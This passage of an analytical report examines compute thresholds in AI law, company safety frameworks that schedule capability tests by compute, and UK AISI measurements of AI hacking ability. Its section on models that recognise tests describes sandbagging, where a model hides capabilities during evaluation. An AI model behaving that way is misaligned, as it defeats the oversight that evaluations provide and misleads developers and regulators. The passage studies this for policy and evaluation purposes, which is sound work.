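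| California's SB 53 | More than $10^{26}$ | Most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than $10^{26}$ | Annual revenue above $500 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", according to the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard is relative to other models, not a fixed level of danger. Developers of models above the threshold must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These rules apply from 2 August 2025 and their enforcement begins on 2 August 2026, according to a timeline in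 European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's other duties but left these on schedule, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to tell the US government about models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and share their safety test results. The order also covered data centres capable of more than $10^{20}$ operations a second, and President Trump revoked it on his first day in office (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*).

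Compute used in the original training run and in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all counts towards SB 53's threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a test based on compute spending, which later amendments replaced with California's revenue test.

A developer can estimate its training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieve. Leaked figures cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. If each chip averaged 150 trillion operations a second, half its peak speed, GPT-4 took about $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations. That is three times the EU threshold but less than a third of the American one.

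The tenfold gap in training compute between the two thresholds corresponds to a drop of about 30% in reducible loss, according to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. Neither text specifies a dangerous ability that appears at its general threshold.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, sets a demanding standard for thresholds by saying they should be "strong predictors" of capability and risk. It calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". It also acknowledges that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after its release.

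The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) more cautiously call training compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability, but the best criterion available for now. Training compute combines model size and the amount of data into one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. Developers also have to reserve chips in advance, so they know before training starts roughly how much compute they will use. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training begins.

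Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended this use of compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), arguing that compute correlates with capability and risk, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. They considered it the best available first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely, but warned against using it alone to decide what safeguards a model needs.

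The main problem is inferring how dangerous a model is from its training compute. Errors in measuring compute matter less. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, and with the exponent of 0.15 from Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, a 30% increase in compute reduces the reducible loss by only about 4%.

Under the EU rules, a developer that wants an exemption for a model above the compute threshold should submit what it knows about the model's expected capabilities, including benchmark scores forecast "based on scaling analyses". The previous section described these forecasting methods, whose errors ranged from under 1 point to 11 points across eight tests of the same two models. The developer has a reason to choose the tests that make its model look weakest. But it must also prove that the model qualifies, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission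 doesn't accept planned safeguards as grounds for an exemption.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI developer Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that people who rely on thresholds overestimate how well they can predict which abilities appear at which scale. One of her examples is the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which outperformed the 180-billion-parameter Falcon model released the year before. Llama used about a fifth of Falcon's training compute, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per training token.

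Heim and Koessler could accept that example and still defend a compute threshold as a first filter, since both models were trained with well under $10^{25}$ operations. They disagree with Hooker partly about how much harm a model below that threshold could do, and in mid-2024 there was little evidence on that.

### How reasoning models broke the trend

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model. Reinforcement learning trains such models to work through a problem at length before answering. They use more inference compute than earlier models did, and use it more effectively.

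In January 2025, Caputo argued that nearly every major law on advanced AI, in force or in draft, was written on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the main source of new capabilities. He warned that these laws could lose their effect just as new methods made the technology riskier.

According to Transformer, each earlier GPT model had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed about $10^{27}$ operations for pretraining. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that it used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released only months earlier. GPT-5 was still the stronger model, and many people had found GPT-4.5 disappointing. A legal threshold set between their pretraining totals would have covered only GPT-4.5.

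This is an estimate, because OpenAI hasn't published either figure. Its relevance to existing laws is also limited, because their thresholds separate the largest models from all the others and aren't meant to rank the largest ones. If both models were above $10^{25}$ operations, the EU rule would have treated them alike. But the result contradicts the assumption that more training compute means more capability, even within one developer's series.

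The reversal may also be temporary. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 advanced chips at the start of 2025, and that a training run of $10^{27}$ operations would have needed at least 200,000 of them for months. OpenAI also needed chips to serve users and run experiments. Reinforcement learning offered similar improvements at much lower cost. Researchers at Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to return to the old trend. Transformer reports that the cost of effective post-training has since risen towards that of pretraining.

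The Commission counts the compute used for both pretraining and reinforcement learning toward the legal threshold. Developers must also count the compute used to generate private training data, including data they throw away.

Some sources of capability do fall outside the count. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The Commission doesn't require the developer to include the compute that trained the larger model. Suppose a developer trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, including 1 trillion generated by a 500-billion-parameter model. Training the small model takes about $1.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations, and generating the text takes about $10^{24}$ more. The counted total is under a third of the EU threshold, even if training the larger model took $10^{26}$ operations.

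The count also excludes inference compute. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about $2 \times 10^{11}$ operations for each token it generates, so 1,000 attempts at a problem, at 100,000 tokens each, take about $2 \times 10^{19}$ operations, or 1/500,000 of the EU threshold. Those extra attempts and tokens could greatly improve the chance of success, but adding their compute to the training total would make no practical difference.

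### Capability gains without a new base model

In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call such improvements "non-model gains" because they don't depend on a better base model. The paper describes three main kinds.

- **Inference gain** comes from spending more compute on each answer. With a new method for combining many attempts, a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 performed about as well as o3-mini, a larger OpenAI reasoning model.
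- **Systems gain** comes from what people build around a model, such as software tools, elaborate prompts or a group of models that divide up the work. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a debugger and a code browser, and it became the first such agent to find a previously unknown software vulnerability.
- **Asset gain** comes from combining a model with something its developer doesn't have, such as a government's classified data on dangerous pathogens.

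Alibaba reported training the Qwen3 series on 36 trillion tokens, so pretraining the 4-billion-parameter model took roughly $9 \times 10^{23}$ operations, less than a tenth of the EU threshold. Goemans and colleagues worry about cases like this because anyone can download the model and improve it without the developer's knowledge. But doing as well as o3-mini on particular benchmarks doesn't make a model dangerous.

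Most of the paper's researchers work at Google DeepMind, which may have an interest in sharing responsibility with the companies that build on its models. They acknowledge that Big Sleep and other prominent examples of systems gain used models at or near the frontier, so the quality of the base model still limited what the added tools could do. This is a strong objection to their argument. They reply that better tools let more people reach dangerous capabilities, even if the most capable systems still need a frontier model. Their reply seems right, and it makes a fixed threshold less useful over time.

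Davidson, Denain and colleagues had already tried to measure such improvements in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They converted each one into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. If $S(C)$ is the score of an ordinary model trained with compute $C$, and $S^{+}(C)$ is the score of the same model after the enhancement, the gain $g$ satisfies

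$$S(gC) = S^{+}(C)$$

Suppose a model trained with $2 \times 10^{24}$ operations scores 40% on a test, and 55% when it can use a web browser. If models without a browser reach 55% only at $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, the browser improves the score on that test as much as ten times the training compute would.

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" surveys published results for tool use, prompting, scaffolding (software that organises a model's work), methods for choosing among several answers, and better training data. Most of these techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some improved it more than a twentyfold increase would. A technique equivalent to a fivefold increase would let a model trained with $2 \times 10^{24}$ operations perform like one at the EU threshold, and one equivalent to a twentyfold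 increase would do the same for a model trained with $5 \times 10^{23}$.

These figures apply only to the task on which each gain was measured. A technique that gives a 20-fold gain on mathematics might do nothing for biology, and the gains from two techniques may overlap instead of multiplying. Davidson and colleagues also ran no experiments of their own. The estimates are therefore rough, but even the lower ones are large compared with the 30% error the Commission allows.

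Goemans and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that specialised datasets can bring gains equivalent to a 1,000-fold increase in pretraining compute. From this, they suggest that restricted government data could have large effects, though they accept that outsiders can hardly estimate how large.

Davidson and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model for these techniques typically cost less than 1% as much as its original training. Under the Commission's guidelines, another company that modifies a model generally takes on the provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company could therefore make a model far better at a dangerous task and stay far below that threshold.

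### Abilities found after the tests

Testers may underestimate what a model will eventually do, because people can keep improving it after its release. Goemans and colleagues call this "elicitation failure". The developer has limited time to test a model before release, while outsiders can try new tools and prompts for as long as it is available. Once someone publishes a method that works, others can copy it with almost no effort.

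They recommend that developers ask what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, rather than look for an absolute limit on its capability. Testers could then report that an attacker with ten engineers, $100,000 of inference compute and three months would probably fail. They would need to update this estimate when compute became cheaper or a better method appeared. Companies that schedule tests by training compute, as the next section describes, may miss such changes because the base model stays the same.

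Forecasting could help estimate how much capability the tests have missed. Goemans and colleagues consider inference gains the most promising to forecast, because researchers have begun to find scaling laws for them. Systems gains are harder to extrapolate, and for restricted assets, even present capabilities are difficult to establish. Goemans and colleagues conclude that safety decisions can't yet depend on such forecasts.

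### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

Post-training isn't wholly unpredictable, however. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues looked for a counterpart to the pretraining laws in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), using over 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) for their experiments. They trained models on mathematics problems and measured the pass rate on similar problems held back from training. It followed an S-shaped curve:

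$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here $C$ is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and $R_0$ is the pass rate before that training starts. The constant $A$ is the ceiling the pass rate approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its total improvement, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training and extended it to 100,000. For a larger model, they fitted it to the first 16,000 and extended it to 45,000. Both runs stayed close to their forecasts.

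This is good evidence that a developer can predict the later part of a stable reinforcement learning run. But the extrapolations covered only twofold and roughly threefold increases in compute, compared with a 10,000-fold increase for OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss. An S-shaped curve also becomes easier to extend once it starts to flatten. Suppose the pass rate starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with $B = 1$ and half the improvement complete after 10,000 GPU-hours. The formula gives 53% at 50,000 GPU-hours and 56% at 100,000, so predicting no improvement between the two would be wrong by only three percentage points.

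The forecast is also possible only after the run has produced enough data to fit the curve, and the curve depends on the training method. Khatri and colleagues found that some methods had higher ceilings than others, and that a method that looked better at first could end up worse. A regulator who knew only the total compute would not know which curve to use. The study's test problems also resembled its training problems, so the results don't show that anyone could predict whether training on mathematics makes a model better at hacking.

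### What a threshold can still do

Without an accurate forecast of capability, a compute threshold can still identify the companies that spend the most on training, and do so before they train their next model. These companies are the most likely to build the most capable models, and they can afford to test them. The revenue tests in California and New York serve much the same purpose.

SB 53 also uses its threshold to gather information. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who may entrench bad rules if they act too early and leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 requires companies to disclose how they manage risks, so that lawmakers can base later laws on better evidence. A mistaken threshold does less damage in such a law than in one that treats every model below it as safe.

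The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than $10^{25}$ operations as a systemic risk, taking into account its number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can use. This is a useful correction to the compute test, but it works only if someone notices the model. If a small model becomes dangerous only with new tools, people may not notice it until after its release, when it is too late to act before training.

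The threshold will also need updating. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would soon exceed the EU's threshold, and that the Commission hadn't committed to changing it despite requests from experts and governments. The Commission should raise the threshold as chips improve and training runs grow if the aim is to pick out the most advanced models, but lower it as algorithms improve if the aim is to catch every model above a fixed level of danger. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability each year, an ability that took $10^{25}$ operations in 2023 would take about $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ in 2026. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities supports raising the threshold, but doing so would leave more models that can match 2023's frontier models below it.

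## Company safety frameworks that schedule tests by compute

Legal compute thresholds use training compute as a sign of danger, but AI developers have also used it to schedule tests. A developer commits to test its models each time their training compute has grown by a set factor, and to add safeguards or stop if the tests find a dangerous capability. The developer then only has to predict that nothing very dangerous will appear before the next test, rather than what a model with 1,000 times the compute could do.

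### If-then commitments

Policies of this kind are built from if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer will delay training or release until certain safeguards are in place. People who disagree about when a capability will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does, and a company doesn't have to pay for expensive safeguards years before they are needed. Holden Karnofsky argued for such commitments in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy.

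According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, the testing organisation ARC Evals (now METR) outlined the basic structure of these policies and helped Anthropic write the first one. OpenAI's framework followed three months later and has a similar structure.

The Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic (2023) published in September sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic put Claude 2, then its newest model, at level 2, for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but pose no significant risk of catastrophe. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded on half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Anthropic also counted abilities that a model would gain from further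 post-training costing less than 1% as much as its original training.

If a test showed that a model was close to level 3 before the required security was ready, Anthropic would pause training. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down access to its weights and consider deleting them.

Long-range forecasts had only a small role. Before each training run, Anthropic would estimate internally what the model would be able to do and how likely it was to reach the next level. These estimates informed executives and the board but did not commit the company to any action.

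### Intervals and buffers

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. All three companies scheduled tests by effective compute, which is training compute adjusted upward for more efficient algorithms.

| First version | Growth in effective compute between tests | Other occasions for testing | Safety buffer |
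|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 times | Every three months | 6 times |
| OpenAI | More than 2 times | After a major algorithmic breakthrough | No figure |
| Google DeepMind | 6 times | After every three months of fine-tuning progress | No figure |

The buffer is the gap, in effective compute, between the point where a test would first give a warning and the point where the model becomes dangerous. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, a test run at 100 units or more gives a warning. A developer that tests at every fourfold increase might test at 99 units, get no warning, and test again at 396. The second test gives the warning, and compute can still grow about 1.5 times before the model becomes dangerous.

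With a threefold buffer, warnings would start at 200 units. A test at 199 would find nothing, and the next, at 796, would come too late. The buffer therefore has to be larger than the interval between tests. Anthropic wanted extra room so that training could continue while staff ran the tests.

The lead time this gives depends on how fast effective compute grows. One example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) assumes ninefold growth in a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months, but in the worst case, with a factor of 1.5 left, the company has only about two. Two months might be enough to train a filter for dangerous requests, but probably not to protect a company's computers against a capable foreign intelligence service.

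Scheduling tests by compute can put them close together early in a training run. Suppose a 90-day run uses 100 times the compute of the previous model, at a constant rate, and a test is due at each fourfold increase. The run reaches 4, 16 and 64 times the earlier total on about days 4, 14 and 58. The first two tests are only about ten days apart, but Anthropic warned that serious testing could take a long time because it would probably require fine-tuning. A partly trained model may also perform worse than a finished model that used the same compute, so a test in the middle of a run may underestimate what that amount of compute can achieve.

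Anthropic suggested tracking effective compute through measures such as cross-entropy loss on a test set. Using the exponent from Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, each fourfold increase in effective compute lowers the reducible loss by about 19%. The schedule therefore relies on the quantity that developers predict best, and uses it only to determine when the next test is due.

Scheduling tests by compute misses improvements that leave the loss unchanged, such as better tools and prompts. Anthropic added the three-monthly tests to catch those, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that a single new technique could use up most of a sixfold buffer. Such a technique may also come from outside the company. Goemans and colleagues cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in autumn 2025.

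OpenAI gave forecasts more weight than Anthropic did. It planned to study how dangerous capabilities change with scale so that it would have more time to prepare safeguards. Some of its rules took effect as soon as it forecast a certain level of risk. In one hypothetical scenario from its framework, staff discover a much better way to prompt a model and project that its hacking risk will become "critical" within six months. OpenAI then stops developing the model until safeguards are in place. Nobody appears to have published a forecast of this kind and measured its error.

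### How a fourfold interval would have worked for GPT-3

GPT-3's score on three-digit addition rose from 8% at 13 billion parameters to 80% at 175 billion. OpenAI trained both models on the same amount of text, so the larger one used about 13.5 times the compute. A developer that started from the smaller model and tested at every fourfold increase in compute would have tested only once between the two models, because the second test would have been due at 16 times the compute. With a different starting point, there could have been two tests between them.

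There are no models between those sizes, so the table's intermediate scores come from an assumed S-shaped curve through the two known scores, with compute on a logarithmic scale.

| Interval | Intermediate tests, as multiples of the smaller model's compute | Scores on the assumed curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2, 4 and 8 | 19%, 40% and 65% |
| 4 times | 4 | 40% |
| 6 times | 6 | 55% |

On this curve, the single reading of 40% would have been a clear warning. On a steeper curve, the reading could have been 10%, leaving the developer to think little had changed, or 75%, leaving almost no time to react.

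On the assumed curve, the size of the buffer also depends on which score the developer treats as a warning. Suppose the ability becomes dangerous at 60%. If the warning score is 10%, compute has to grow by a factor of about 5.9 to get from the warning to the danger level, which is more than the fourfold interval between tests. If the warning score is 20%, the factor is only about 3.4, and the ability could pass from below the warning to above the danger level between two tests. But the developer has to choose a warning score before it has seen the whole curve, so it cannot know how large a buffer that score provides.

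Testing at every fourfold increase in compute assumes that compute must grow at least fourfold between the first detectable sign of a capability and the point where it becomes dangerous. Scaling laws do not guarantee this. A metric that gives partial credit may widen the gap by revealing the capability earlier.

More frequent testing doesn't help if the tests leave out the relevant ability. *AI governance challenges part 1*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, points out that a model that lies in none of 100 tests might still lie in other circumstances. It concludes that policies such as Anthropic's are not enough on their own to protect the public. Anthropic's first policy did not claim that its tests were comprehensive. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz raised a related worry that OpenAI's practice of learning from successive releases might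 fail to anticipate the most dangerous situations, "where something discontinuous happens".

### Why Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer

In October 2024, just over a year after setting its original numbers, Anthropic extended the three-month testing interval to six months and dropped the sixfold buffer, but kept the fourfold compute interval. Anthropic explains that testing every three months had made its teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. The extension was therefore a response to the difficulty of measurement.

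Anthropic removed the buffer because, according to the change log, the science of evaluations was not yet mature enough for anyone to predict with confidence exactly how large the buffer needed to be. The new policy instead called for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's performance.

Anthropic (2026) also keeps a public record of the policy's revisions, which includes an October 2024 review of its own compliance. According to the review, the latest round of tests had finished three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. In one area of risk, not named in the review, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish a sixfold buffer and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

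The missing buffer matters much more than the missed deadline, because the schedule depends on a warning that comes early enough. Anthropic judged the risk to be minimal because capabilities were then improving "more smoothly with scale", and said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. The method was intended to avoid long-range forecasts, but it still needed a short-range forecast that Anthropic couldn't make with confidence.

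### OpenAI's move from compute to releases

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties testing mainly to deployments. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, major new agents (including those used only internally), and significant changes to existing models, such as allowing customers to fine-tune them. OpenAI tests a model during development if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. The first version required a test whenever effective compute doubled, whatever the company expected to find. Under the second version, if a forecast is too low, OpenAI could leave a dangerous model untested until it is close to release.

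OpenAI says it revised the framework partly because development had sped up. Advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training than before, so it released them more often and needed faster tests. It introduced automated tests for every covered model, followed by slower expert investigations when the results call for them. This explanation has more to do with the new sources of capability than with rivals.

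Citing competition, OpenAI also changed its framework to let it lower its own requirements if a rival releases a model with dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge that it is lowering its requirements, and judge that overall risk won't meaningfully increase. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the rival's. These conditions limit how far standards can fall in one step, but several companies with similar clauses could still lower their standards one after another.

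If a model reaches "Critical" capability, the second version of OpenAI's framework still requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model could reach that level, for instance, by finding and exploiting serious flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy dropped its general commitment to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, identifies competition as the company's main justification. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research.

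Anthropic (2026) also blames the difficulty of measurement. It had expected clear moments when a model crossed a threshold, and hoped to use them to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models approached some thresholds without clearly crossing them. In biology, they passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, and its results were also ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

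The announcement cites two further obstacles: US politics had turned against regulation, and no single company could meet some of the safeguards Anthropic had in mind for later levels. As an example, it quotes a RAND report saying that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

Unpredictability plays a smaller part in these explanations. In the 2026 policy, Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It now recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety, in place of a fixed list of controls for each future level.

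Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Ambiguous tests make this worse, since a company can choose the interpretation that suits it without saying anything clearly false. Williams and Freund were concerned about losing the pause commitment but came to view the update more favourably, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company wouldn't keep. Their preference is reasonable, but it also means outsiders should give less weight to any developer's promise to stop.

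Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.4 contains no compute interval. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable one. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated AI research than those it has already analysed.

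If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it increases by a factor of 1.7 to 3 in the three to six months between reports. At that rate, the reports come more often than tests at every fourfold increase would. But the reporting interval stays the same when progress speeds up, and one large run could pass several fourfold steps between reports.

Version 3.4 still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations: when it has a clear lead in developing highly capable models, and when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it hasn't yet matched. Both conditions depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors, and it admits it often won't know enough to tell whether they are met.

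### The forecasting duty in the EU's Code of Practice

While these companies were loosening their schedules, the European Union asked developers for longer-range forecasts. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter must define tiers of systemic risk and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have already reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys or forecasts made with other developers. They must also explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

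This requires more than a scaling law can provide, because a developer has to predict when a dangerous capability will appear, accounting for the effects of post-training, new tools and its own research plans. An estimate such as "between six months and three years" would often be honest but of limited use for deciding when to strengthen security.

The duty could become more useful over time, as regulators compare a developer's past ranges with the actual dates. If the developer gives each range an 80% chance of containing the true date, but only half of them do, regulators will know to treat its next range as too narrow. They can make this comparison only if the tiers have clear boundaries. If tests can't show whether a model has reached a tier, as happened with Anthropic's biology tests, there is no definite date to compare with the range.

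### Models that recognise tests

Testing at compute or calendar intervals works only if test scores show roughly what a model can do. They don't if the model responds differently when its input looks like a test. It might recognize a test from a familiar question format or an artificial setting that real users rarely create. OpenAI lists this problem as "sandbagging", which it defines as the ability and tendency to respond to evaluations in a way that differs significantly from performance under real conditions. Anthropic warned in 2023 that a future model might be aware enough to conceal its capabilities from some tests, and wrote in its 2026 policy that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

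Suppose the model tested at four times the compute of the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 can answer 40% of the questions. If it recognises 80% of them as test questions and answers all of those wrongly, it will score 8%, the same as the smaller model, and the developer will see no progress.

Testing twice as often wouldn't correct this error, because it would affect every score. The error may also grow with scale, since recognising a test is itself an ability. If that ability improves alongside the dangerous one being tested, the scores will become less reliable as the model becomes more dangerous. Developers can set a safety buffer to cover a known delay in the warning, but they can't do the same for an error of unknown size.

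Ordinary safety training can produce a similar error even if the model doesn't recognise the test, because it may refuse a dangerous task that it could complete. OpenAI deals with this by testing a version that rarely refuses. For sandbagging, it proposes either finding a way to bring out the hidden ability or assuming the highest ability consistent with the results. In the example, testers who knew that the model recognised at most 80% of the questions could divide 8% by 0.2 and get an upper limit of 40%. If they knew only that it recognised at most 95%, the same calculation would give 160%, which sets no limit because a score can't exceed 100%.

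Fine-tuning a model on the dangerous task may reveal an ability that would otherwise stay hidden. Fine-tuning is less useful for checking how the model behaves in ordinary use, because it can change that behaviour.

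## Hacking capability in 2025 and 2026: measured trends and the models that exceeded them

A safety buffer works only if warning signs appear before an ability becomes dangerous. Hacking is a good test of this because a British government body was already measuring how fast AI models were improving at it when two models performed well above the trend in spring 2026.

### How AISI measures hacking ability

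The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a set of self-contained hacking tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It uses a model's success rates across all the tasks to calculate the model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a time horizon of 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

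AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task. The limit understates what the best models can do, but it keeps old and new results comparable.

To measure the trend, AISI fits an exponential curve to the results of the most capable models at each date:

$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$$

Here $H_0$ is the horizon at the start, $t$ is the time since then and $d$ is the doubling time. In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months. An internal estimate in February 2026, covering the period since reasoning models appeared in late 2024, was 4.7 months. The second estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Data on software tasks from the testing organisation METR gave a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

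The table shows how a 16-minute horizon would grow under each estimate.

| Time elapsed | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 27 minutes | 39 minutes |
| 12 months | 45 minutes | 1 hour 34 minutes |
| 24 months | 2 hours 8 minutes | 9 hours 11 minutes |

So three months of new data and analysis changed the two-year projection by a factor of more than four. AISI reasonably describes its curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law, but a government deciding how quickly to repair its computer systems would have had little other evidence to use.

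### Two models above the trend

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. By May, AISI had tested it and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found that the two models substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether the results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

AISI also couldn't measure precisely how far above the trend Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were. The longest task in its set takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit. Estimating a time horizon well requires some tasks that the model fails, and AISI had almost none left, so its estimates were least precise for these two models, which officials most needed to know about.

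Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) partly avoids this problem by combining about fifteen hacking and security benchmarks, some of them newer and harder. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Someone who had extended the earlier trend would have expected a model like Mythos Preview around November 2026, and defences planned for that date would have been about seven months late.

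Epoch AI separates two hacking skills: finding flaws in software and building exploits, which are working ways to take advantage of a flaw. The jump in exploit building is clear. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, call it a "step-change" and say it was one of Anthropic's main reasons for withholding a general release. Anthropic instead gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software.

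The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free model use, so some of the rise may have come from more searching. The security company AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than earlier tools.

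Curl is an unusually hard case because other tools had already found the easier flaws. But if older models were good at finding flaws, the dangerous change in April was narrower than a general leap in hacking, and forecasters would have needed a separate trend for exploits to predict it.

### The simulated network attack

A real attack requires many successes in a row, which short tasks don't test. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's network with 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, each made ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

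AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and was the first model to finish, which it did three times. Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. In May, AISI reported that a later checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

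These samples are small, so a model that finished three of ten attempts could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If two equally good models had three successes between them in 20 attempts, a particular one of them would have all three about one time in ten. The step counts are better evidence of improvement than the number of finished attacks because they include information from every attempt.

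A modest improvement in reliability per step could produce the seemingly abrupt change from no finished attacks to three, because an attack succeeds only if every step does. If the steps were independent, a model that got each one right 90% of the time would finish about 3% of attacks, and one that got each right 99% of the time would finish about 72%. Finishing 30% would take about 96.3% reliability per step, and finishing 60% would take about 98.4%.

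Real steps aren't independent, for several reasons:

- A model can try again after a failure. AISI found that models kept making progress as they used more tokens, so many failures are temporary.
- Steps that need the same skill tend to succeed or fail together.
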